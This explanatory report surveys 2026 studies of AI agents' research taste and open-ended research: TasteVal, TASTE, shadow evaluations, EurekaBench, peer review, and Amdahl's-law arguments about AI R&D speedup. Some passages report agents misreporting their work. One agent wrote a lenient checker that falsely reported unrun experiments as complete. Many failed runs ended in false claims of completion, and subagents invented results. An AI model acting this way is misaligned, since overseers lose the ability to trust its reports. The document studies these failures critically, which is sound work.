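Anthropic studied choices its researchers made between January and March 2026 while using Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice sent the session off course and the session later recovered. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

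The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time. By April 2026, the figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 64%. Anthropic considers this an early sign that models are getting better at day-to-day research decisions.

Anthropic chose moments when it already knew the researcher's choice could have been better, so the 64% doesn't mean Mythos Preview has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. An average chess player would often find a better move than a master if we looked only at positions where the master had blundered. Some of the detours may also have been sensible decisions that happened to turn out badly.

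To check the judge for bias, Anthropic also tested it on a second set of 127 moments, described in a footnote, in which the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is reassuring because a judge that always favored Claude would have done so here too.

The two sets allow a rough calculation. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, then its suggestion would win more than half the time overall only if researchers' choices had room for improvement in more than about 68% of cases:

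0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.50, which gives p > 0.68.

Anthropic doesn't report the real share. The calculation also somewhat understates the model's performance, because a suggestion that only equals a strong human move doesn't count as better.

The selection effect matters much less for comparisons between models, because all of them faced the same moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore better evidence than either figure alone. With 129 moments, though, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points.

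### Comparing proposals before anyone runs them

Researchers often have to choose between projects before they have any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. AI safety is a difficult case because much of the research concerns the risks of future systems, and nobody can yet check the answers.

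Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To get reliable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. Researchers who had taken no part in that discussion agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time.

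Claude Fable 5 matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Much of Fable 5's shortfall came from a small group of pairs. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which means it got only about a quarter right on the 18 pairs that answered the same question, worse than guessing. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often judged by that anyway. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 points. Some of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers may therefore reflect a failure to follow the instructions, which would be easier to fix than poor judgment.

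People found the task difficult as well. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues analyzed the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 23% to different expectations about what would work, and 21% to giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. The 77% figure covers the cases where researchers were surest, so it doesn't measure their accuracy on research decisions in general.

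Mahajan and colleagues avoided opinions and used citations. They took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving the reasoning of language models and fitted a line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

citations(t) = a + bt.

The slope b, called citation velocity, is meant to show how much a paper helped other researchers. Models read short descriptions of two papers' methods, without the results, and picked the better project. The researchers combined many of these choices into a ranking and measured how closely it matched the ranking by citations.

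Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when told that citations were the goal. Mahajan and colleagues set a rough standard for superhuman taste at 0.525, which Gemini scored when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods. Those sections often hint at how well an idea worked. They concluded that the models fell short of superhuman taste, but not that the models were worse than people, since no people took the test.

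They also doubt their own measure, because citations may reflect a famous author or a large computing budget. Researchers need taste largely to avoid ideas that will fail, but the sample contained few of those because every paper in it had been published and cited at least 20 times. The models are also now a year old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

### From the next experiment to a research program

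TasteVal has the best measure of the four because it depends on the experiments' actual results. Scores in the other three depend on an AI judge, researchers' preferences or citations. A model with better taste than the researchers in TASTE would lose points whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

In tests based on published research, agreement with a paper's own recommendations may also have little to do with taste. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models the results of a project and two possible next steps, one of which the project's own researchers had recommended. The models picked the recommended step consistently in 45% to 67.5% of cases. Always picking the option whose wording was closest to the project description would have scored 80%.

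TasteVal's weakness is that it tests only how agents pursue a problem that someone else has chosen. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom. Six models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, read recent papers about language processing and proposed small experiments in sets of five, each set inspired by one paper. The agents ranked the experiments within each set, and a separate agent then tried to run all 415.

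Three AI reviewers classed only 5% of the experiments as opening a new direction, and 44% were on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the paper alone. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same experiment, whether they worked alone or as a team. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the first experiment the agent had written down did about as well. The agents could produce worthwhile experiments, but Kanke found little evidence that they could tell which of their own were best.

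Opus 5.5 did far better in TasteVal than in Kanke's test, perhaps because in TasteVal it got results back after each experiment. It could correct a mediocre first choice over the next 20 experiments. In Kanke's test it had to commit before seeing any results, which is closer to the position of someone choosing a research program. However, AI systems supplied all the labels in that test too, and no people took it.

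Other evidence suggests that models are better at devising methods than at choosing problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with research published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad tasks and methods that researchers took up, but rarely their concrete approaches. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked models to propose studies of American politics, and graders compared these with papers by a leading political scientist. The graders usually preferred the newest models' study designs but often found those models' questions less valuable.

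The human graders in that study didn't consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is hard to say how far models fall short or what a perfect score would mean. Choosing a research program is even harder to test, because it involves a series of problems over several years and the results may depend on discoveries that nobody expected. None of these studies covers decisions on that scale. Even in a project lasting several days, agents make errors of judgment that a short test would miss.

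### Taste as a trainable skill

The rapid progress in TasteVal supports Anthropic's suggestion that models will acquire taste as they have acquired other abilities, especially because Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste. If taste has improved this much as a by-product of general progress, direct training might improve it faster.

General progress doesn't seem to improve every kind of taste equally. Claude Opus 5 slightly beat the best experts in TasteVal, with a multiplier of 1.29, but did no better than chance at comparing safety proposals in TASTE. Extra reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy in TASTE from 48% to 60% but didn't reliably help the other models. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some of them, but many adopted crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

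Feedback may explain the difference. A model that picks a poor experiment in a TasteVal task can find out within hours. At Opus 5.5's average cost of $282 an attempt, a thousand practice attempts would cost a company under $300,000, although it would first need many more tasks. A poor choice of problem takes far longer to recognize, and by then so much else has happened that a bad result may have other causes. Past research could provide many examples at once, but someone would have to label the good choices, and the labels available so far are mostly citations and the opinions of researchers who often disagree.

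## Research questions that have no score

Someone can choose the problem for an agent and still be unable to say what a good answer would look like. In the sparse attention example, a version that loses less quality can be scored by measuring the loss, but an explanation of why models lose track of facts in long documents has no such score. A researcher who takes on that question has to decide what would count as an explanation and how much evidence it needs. If the first explanation fails, they also have to judge whether to repair it, drop it or ask a better question.

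Without a verifier to pick out the good attempts, the agent has to judge them itself, and a hasty decision on the first day can spoil the whole project.

### Unpublished papers as a test

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced the shadow evaluation, a way to test agents on research questions that have no score. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

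The research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behavior, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Its accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given, and the correct answers often arrive too late to reveal the problem. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has fallen, but not when the data have changed without affecting accuracy. A score can measure how often such an alarm is right, but not whether the idea behind it deserves a paper.

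Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different developers. Each had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, additional credit for renting chips, and access to the open web. The researchers added the sixth day after both agents had submitted drafts that their own AI reviewers rated a weak reject. The researchers also patched a bug in the harness and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice specific to either question.

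The authors rejected both papers. On the conference's six-point scale, the personas paper got a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He gave it 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark, but only 1 for clarity.

The engineering went much better. Nine collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. Instead, the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and reviewed the literature well enough to impress both graders. Their first hypotheses resembled ones that the human authors had tried early on. The personas agent also found that training a model to imitate the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, a minor result that interested Africa.

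### How the two projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five kinds of failure. One was poor judgment about what evidence a claim needs. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "proof by example". The agent had also relied mostly on artificially altered data and turned to naturally shifted data only near the end.

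The same agent failed to backtrack. It considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours. More than a hundred hours remained before the original deadline, but it never tried a fundamentally different approach and made the failure its main finding. The personas agent also committed too early, but because its first method gave some positive results. It had planned to spend up to two days comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours without pursuing the other two.

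The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. The TabPFN agent revised its paper through ten rounds of review, and its AI reviewers rated it a weak reject every time. They raised many of the faults that Nguyen later found, including that the paper drew a general conclusion from six failed signals. In response, the agent mostly narrowed its claims and added caveats. Africa saw the same pattern in the personas project, where the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

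The agents also managed time and money poorly. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

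Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. On a long project, a harness has to condense earlier material to fit what the model can read at once, and the condensed version can leave out instructions.

The page limit and the unspent budget are the least worrying of these failures, because a simple program could count pages and prompt an agent to keep working. It is much harder to write a program that determines whether six failed ideas support a general conclusion or the agent should try a seventh.

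### Out of ideas or locked in

The study's coauthors disagree about the underlying cause. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as a lack of creative problem solving, while some coauthors see "epistemic lock-in", meaning the agents settled on an early conclusion and could no longer make good use of evidence against it.

A fresh copy that hasn't seen the early results might do better if the agent is locked in, but it will soon run out of ideas too if the agent lacks them. There is some evidence for lock-in, since the opening hypotheses were good and AI reviewers with no part in the project could see what was wrong with it. The agents could have started subagents with a clean memory but rarely used them to begin again. However, restarting can lose useful knowledge along with bad assumptions, as it usually did when Li and colleagues erased agents' memories. Giving fresh agents the same question,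 some with a list of the failed approaches and some without, could help separate the two explanations.

The harness could also have been at fault. Cong Lu, a co-creator of the AI Scientist research system, argued in a *Nature* news story (translated into Chinese as Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究*, 2026) that the agents had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would easily fix some of their problems. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study by two of its authors, objected that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring depend on both the model and the harness.

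Kirgis and colleagues had already tried some of this. After agents committed too quickly in pilot runs, the researchers told them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The agents still committed early. The researchers also repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent improved on the first run by finding a dataset with a real shift. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for testing its chosen method properly or writing the paper. A fault specific to OpenClaw is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a much better harness might still help.

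The study has other limits. It covers only two papers, and its graders were coauthors of the evaluation who knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Each grader also had a favorite answer to the question. Some members of the core team are publicly skeptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. The team released the full reviews, and the logs for the paper that has since become public, so that others can check.

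Bias might explain the difference between a 2 and a 3, but not the page count or the choice of artificial data. The lack of a human comparison is a more serious problem. The original research took months, and nobody knows what a skilled researcher new to the question would produce in six days. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its sweeping negative claim.

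### Newer models and a written standard

The models in the shadow evaluations are no longer the best, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger ones. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is the closest study to a repeat. In it, Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists also wrote down what a successful follow-up would have to establish. About half of the 15 projects are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its results become useless.

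Nine agents each wrote a paper on every project, with no time limit and up to five chances to resume work after stopping. They knew all the conditions in advance, so they didn't have to set the standard themselves. This makes the test easier than a shadow evaluation in one important way.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, but the test was strict, since a single missing log file was enough for a paper to fail. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine agents, met 84% of the conditions on the content of the work. An agent that meets each of 20 independent conditions at that rate will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. If a paper needs only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, Astra passes on four of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on three. Nobody had carried out these projects before, so there are no human papers for comparison.

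The papers did have scientific failures, however. Of the 135 papers, 83 missed the targets the scientists had set for the results, and 104 had inadequate analysis or explanations. Lee and colleagues also audited the logs of 64 runs from an earlier set of 105. They found that the agents backtracked too little in 34 runs and checked their own work too leniently in 58.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when trained on 80% of the data but lost to it when trained on all of the data. The method also missed its efficiency target and did worse on all three new materials. The agent acknowledged these shortfalls, then framed the paper around them instead of going back to improve the method. It had no deadline and had not reached its goal, so it could have kept working, although an honest negative result can be good science.

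A lenient check can hide missing work, as it did in a run by Claude Fable 5. The agent planned to test four types of method at two sizes, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected experiments from the program rather than the plan. The checker reported that all 41 experiments were complete, although four planned ones had never run, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

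Agents often claim success wrongly on ordinary tasks too. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. The verifier would catch these false claims on a scored task, but a person may have to read the paper and the code to catch them on an open question.

Newer models make far fewer false claims about their work. In the papers that Lee and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.8 falsely claimed to have completed some work in nine of 15 cases, compared with two for Opus 5.5 and one for GPT-6 Astra. Astra graded the papers, including its own, so its lead should be treated with some caution.

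Kirgis and colleagues found no significant deception by Opus 4.8. They caught subagents inventing or misreporting results five times, but the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check, corrected every case. A harness that requires such checks may remove many false claims, but it would not have given the agents a better research idea.

### Accurate predictions and missing insights

A model of the world can predict well without explaining much. Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the difference in *EurekaBench*, using 26 unsolved or partly solved problems, mostly in the natural sciences, with three in computer science. An agent starts with a puzzling observation and runs experiments in a simulator or on existing data or models. It then submits a mechanism, made up of a written explanation and a program that makes predictions.

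The researchers score the program's predictions on data that the agent hasn't seen. To score insight, they worked with experts to write 306 yes-or-no questions about what a perfect mechanism would explain. In a problem about Antarctic ice shelves, for example, the questions cover why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched, and how its resistance depends on direction. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, examine the mechanism and can run further experiments with it, but they can't change it. They answer yes only if they can show with evidence how the insight follows. For each problem,

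insight score = questions answered yes / all insight questions.

The judges also check that the mechanism respects basic facts of the field. The table shows some of the results.

| | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Mechanisms that failed the basic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
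| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists' mechanisms but supported far fewer insights. Fable 5.1 and Astra had the same accuracy, so a researcher who saw only the prediction scores would have no reason to prefer one to the other, but their insight scores differed by 13 points.

The comparison is biased toward the humans, though. The experts drew many of the questions from what human scientists had already found, and an agent gets no credit for an insight that isn't on the list. The human mechanisms also represent the current state of research on each problem, while an agent had one chip and four hours. The 27-point gap between Fable 5.1 and the scientists therefore probably overstates the difference in ability.

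Other evidence suggests that the agents' scores are too generous. When the judges could not run their own experiments, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%, so almost half of the insights credited to it depended on the judges' later experiments with its mechanism. Geng and colleagues also had experts read some of the submissions. A fusion scientist thought Fable 5.1's work on a reactor design was the best they had reviewed, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's. The agent had identified a numerical setting in the simulator as a possible cause of one result, but it didn't change the setting to check.

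Fable 5.1 did much better when the researchers put the insight questions in its instructions. Insights then contributed 32.5 percentage points more to its overall score on a neuroscience problem and 15.8 more on the reactor. Much of its difficulty on these two problems was therefore in knowing what to explain. Scientists facing a new observation don't have a list of questions to work from, so an agent that needs one still depends on someone else to decide what needs explaining.

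### Peer review as a test

Journals and conferences judge work that has no score by asking other researchers to review it. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI and its collaborators tested the AI Scientist this way, submitting three papers it had written to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. Reviewers did not know who or what had written each paper. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

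Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) calls a 2025 workshop paper the first fully AI-written paper to pass formal peer review. But Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who described the system in *Nature*, note that workshops have a substantially lower bar than the main conference. Also in 2025, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

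Acceptance is weak evidence of a paper's quality, even at a top conference. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees each review the same subset of that year's submissions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Reviewers also have little time, and the conference doesn't expect them to check every line.

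Developers can exploit this randomness by submitting many papers. If each of 20 papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 88%. A company that announced only the acceptance would seem to have a capable system, although reviewers reject nine in ten of its papers. The AI Scientist had one of three papers accepted, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

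*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with a team of AI agents. Three broke down while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the research. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author.

More recent studies often use AI reviewers, which are faster but have their own problems. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers judged them acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty. The researchers had not compared these reviewers with human ones, so the marks could be too high or too low.

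The shadow evaluations suggest that AI reviewers may be too lenient. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that experts later rejected, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. The agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance, but since both papers were poor, we can't tell whether those reviewers would have recognized a good one.

AI reviewers are more useful when they can check a result directly. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. People supplied the broad topics, and most of the experiments were on language models small enough for other agents to rerun the code. Agents reliably found errors when they reran it. In the first group, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. The agents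 overall produced few new ideas, however, and rerunning an experiment can't show whether its question was worth asking.

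## Whether faster AI progress needs discovery or only faster execution

Agents that fail on open questions could still speed up AI research a great deal, because much of the work is building, running and fixing things. Researchers disagree about how much progress faster execution can bring if people still have to set the direction.

### The bottleneck argument

Some people expect a limit on how much faster execution alone can speed up AI progress. They argue that research needs both execution and direction, that extra execution can't replace missing direction, and that AI has sped up only execution. If every step is necessary, a project takes at least as long as the steps that haven't sped up. For example, if people need a month to choose a problem and judge the results, the project takes at least a month, even if agents write the code instantly.

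Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the limit. Let p be the share of the original time that goes to work AI speeds up, and s the factor by which AI speeds it up. Then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 90 for execution and 10 for direction. Agents that execute ten times as fast would cut execution to 9 days and the whole project to 19, making it 5.3 times as fast. Direction would then take up 53% of the time instead of 10%. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, where the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

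| Share of time AI speeds up (p) | Execution 10 times as fast | Execution 100 times as fast | Execution takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If execution takes up half of research time (p = 0.5), speeding it up a hundredfold instead of tenfold makes research only about 9% faster overall. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the maximum overall speedup.

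Both sides of the dispute cite this law, but they disagree about p, the share of the work that AI speeds up. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the work that suits AI would make overall progress only slightly faster. By the formula, a hundredfold speedup makes overall progress less than 1.5 times faster only if p is below about a third. Anthropic has already met one such bottleneck, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. But it estimates that direction-setting is a single-digit percentage of the work, which implies a p of more than 0.9 and a maximum overall speedup of more than tenfold.

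### Estimates of p, in 2024 and since

The disagreement predates the agents. In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers, all of whom expected engineering to be the main route to automation over the next five years. Two thought that agents would be writing code and running experiments from plain-language descriptions by the end of that period. Two others expected only a modest effect, and one interviewee called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

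The interviewees' answers about sparse attention imply limits on how much such an agent could speed up their work. One thought it would automate 60% of their time, which implies a speedup of at most 2.5 times. Another thought the same work would take hours or days in a project of several months, which implies almost no speedup. If the work takes three days out of sixty, for example, the limit is 1.05 times.

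Six of the eight researchers doubted that AI would manage the sample tasks soon. The optimists were closer to right, since agents now routinely carry out well-specified experiments. In 2024 the researchers mainly disagreed about when agents would be able to do the engineering. Agents can now do much of it, and the main disagreement is about how much that helps.

The interviews also show why p is hard to measure. Planning overlapped with designing experiments and reading other people's work, so Owen could not say how long planning took. Researchers may also need to know the details of an implementation to judge its results. If so, handing over the coding slows the remaining human work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been doing.

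The value of p also depends on whether one counts human hours or calendar days. Suppose a sparse attention project takes 5 days of choosing and judging, 55 days of coding and debugging, and 40 days of waiting for training runs. Execution fills 92% of the human hours, which limits the speedup to a factor of 12. But instant coding and debugging would cut the calendar time only from 100 days to 45, a speedup of 2.2. A researcher can fill the waiting time with other projects only if there are chips to run them on, so much of the argument about direction is also about compute.

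### Anthropic's case for incremental progress

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic responds to the objection that choosing problems matters most. It argues that big ideas are rare and that most progress comes from incremental work, which Claude already does very well. Anthropic adds that the pace of large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how fast. It concludes that progress would keep accelerating, with the gains compounding, even if Claude never acquired good research taste.

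Big ideas are rare, but they may still account for much of AI progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023. A company could improve its models through small steps for years and still get most of its long-run progress from a few big ideas. If the small steps are mainly ways of exploiting the last big idea, they should also become harder to find as that idea ages. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, progress levels off until someone finds a replacement for the Transformer, though Anthropic considers this unlikely.

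Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, are a more recent test. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit those three measures best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. This looks like the result of a single big idea, but it also fits Anthropic's picture of scaling up what works. Developers made several changes within the same few months, including using more compute when models answered questions and relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. None of these methods was new to the field.

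There is good evidence that Claude can do incremental work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally need two or three days. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded. In many of these tasks, as in the training-speed test, it is fairly obvious when the problem has gone away.

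The conclusion about compounding doesn't follow from these premises alone. If p stays fixed, better agents raise s, but each increase in s adds less to the overall speedup. At a p of 0.95, going from tenfold to hundredfold execution raises the overall speedup from 6.9 to 16.8, but a thousandfold raises it only to 19.6. Progress would be much faster, but the speedup would level off. For acceleration to continue, agents also have to take over more of the remaining human work, and at a high p most of that work is direction. AI can therefore bring the large speedup Anthropic claims without research taste, but for the speedup to keep compounding, as Anthropic also claims, agents would need either some taste or enough new compute to change the calculation.

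### Whether more experiments can replace better ones

Amdahl's law applies when a project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. But when experiments take fewer resources, researchers can test several ideas instead of choosing between them, so running more experiments can partly replace judgment about which ideas to pursue.

Suppose a team has the people to build 20 experiments a month and the chips to run 100. It chooses carefully, and 10% of its experiments produce an improvement, which is two a month. Agents could build the other 80 experiments, but these are ideas the team would have rejected, and only 4% of them work. That adds 3.2 improvements a month, for a total of 5.2. The team makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although the share of its experiments that work falls from 10% to 5.2%.

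This works only because the team had unused chips. Once it runs 100 experiments a month, a faster coder no longer helps, and the team can improve only by choosing better experiments, using less compute for each one, or buying more chips. A company that already keeps its chips busy is at this limit from the start, and every poor experiment it runs takes the place of a better one. OpenAI says compute already limits progress and may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

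More experiments also produce more false positives. If 5% of useless changes look like improvements by chance, the team's original 20 experiments produced about one false improvement for every two real ones. The full 100 produce nearly five false ones alongside the 5.2 real ones. Someone has to tell them apart, either by repeating runs, which uses chips, or by using judgment, the scarce resource that the extra experiments were supposed to replace. Anthropic describes something similar among its staff, who now generate far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

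Running many experiments can therefore make up for mediocre choices of what to try when trials take little compute and their results can be checked reliably, as in much efficiency work. It is a poor substitute for good choices when each trial requires a large training run. The tradeoff between the number of experiments and the quality of choices may also be less severe than it was, because agents don't necessarily choose worse than people do. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 got more out of each chip hour than the best human experts, although only on problems that people had chosen and scored.

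### Climbing measurable hills

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that agents can speed up work that has a clear measure of success. Agents do this by hill climbing, making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. They expect quick progress in the near term wherever such a measure exists, especially in making existing AI systems faster and more efficient. They doubt that hill climbing will produce explosive progress or recursive self-improvement across AI research as a whole, partly because of the poor results of the shadow evaluations. However, they call those findings tentative and say it is unclear whether open-ended research is a necessary step.

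Efficiency is a narrow goal with broad effects, which makes their position harder to defend. If agents find a way to train a model with half the operations, the company can train a better model on the same chips or run twice as many experiments of every kind, including those that test ideas nobody can score. This could ease the shortage of compute that limits the rest of the work.

Cheaper training helps only if researchers know what to train. If current training methods can't give a model good judgment about open problems, halving their cost may not change that. Anthropic concedes that it is unclear whether they can.

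Narayanan and Kapoor also expect bottlenecks that nobody has recognized yet because they aren't slowing progress now. Few people saw the need for high-quality practice environments for reinforcement learning, or for new energy supplies for data centers, until companies needed them. These examples make further surprises likely, but they are weaker evidence that the surprises will stop progress, since companies invested heavily in both and AI kept improving.

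Anthropic's cautious reading and Narayanan and Kapoor's view both allow for faster progress while people keep setting the direction. They differ over how large the speedup can get and whether agents will start setting the direction before the gains from execution run out.

### What agents do at OpenAI and Anthropic

Company data could help determine p. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites OpenAI's November report as giving 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day.

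OpenAI also estimated how often agents complete, without help, the tasks that researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the same months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time may save a researcher only a modest amount of time. Suppose a task would take the researcher three hours by hand. Explaining it to an agent takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes 30, and if the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating would take 3.06 hours on average, slightly longer than doing the work by hand. At October's rate of 46%, it would take 2.37 hours, a speedup of about 1.3 times.

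In the same example calculation, the speedup depends heavily on the kind of task. The 79% success rate that Udinmwen reports for monitoring training runs gives a speedup of 2.2, while the 25% rate for complex model-serving code gives none. Researchers should do better in practice, because a failed attempt often leaves something useful and a person can step in partway. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

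OpenAI's evidence on whether agents help direct research is mixed. The minimal share of planning in agents' output proves little, since plans are short. The interviews in the November report are more informative. Researchers still criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI sampled. But they said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. If Codex contributed as described, the premise that AI has automated only execution was already going out of date by November.

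Anthropic measures the same shift with an index that gives more weight to work that takes people longer. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. Leading corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where a person only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that, to build the index, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated the degree of automation. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none.

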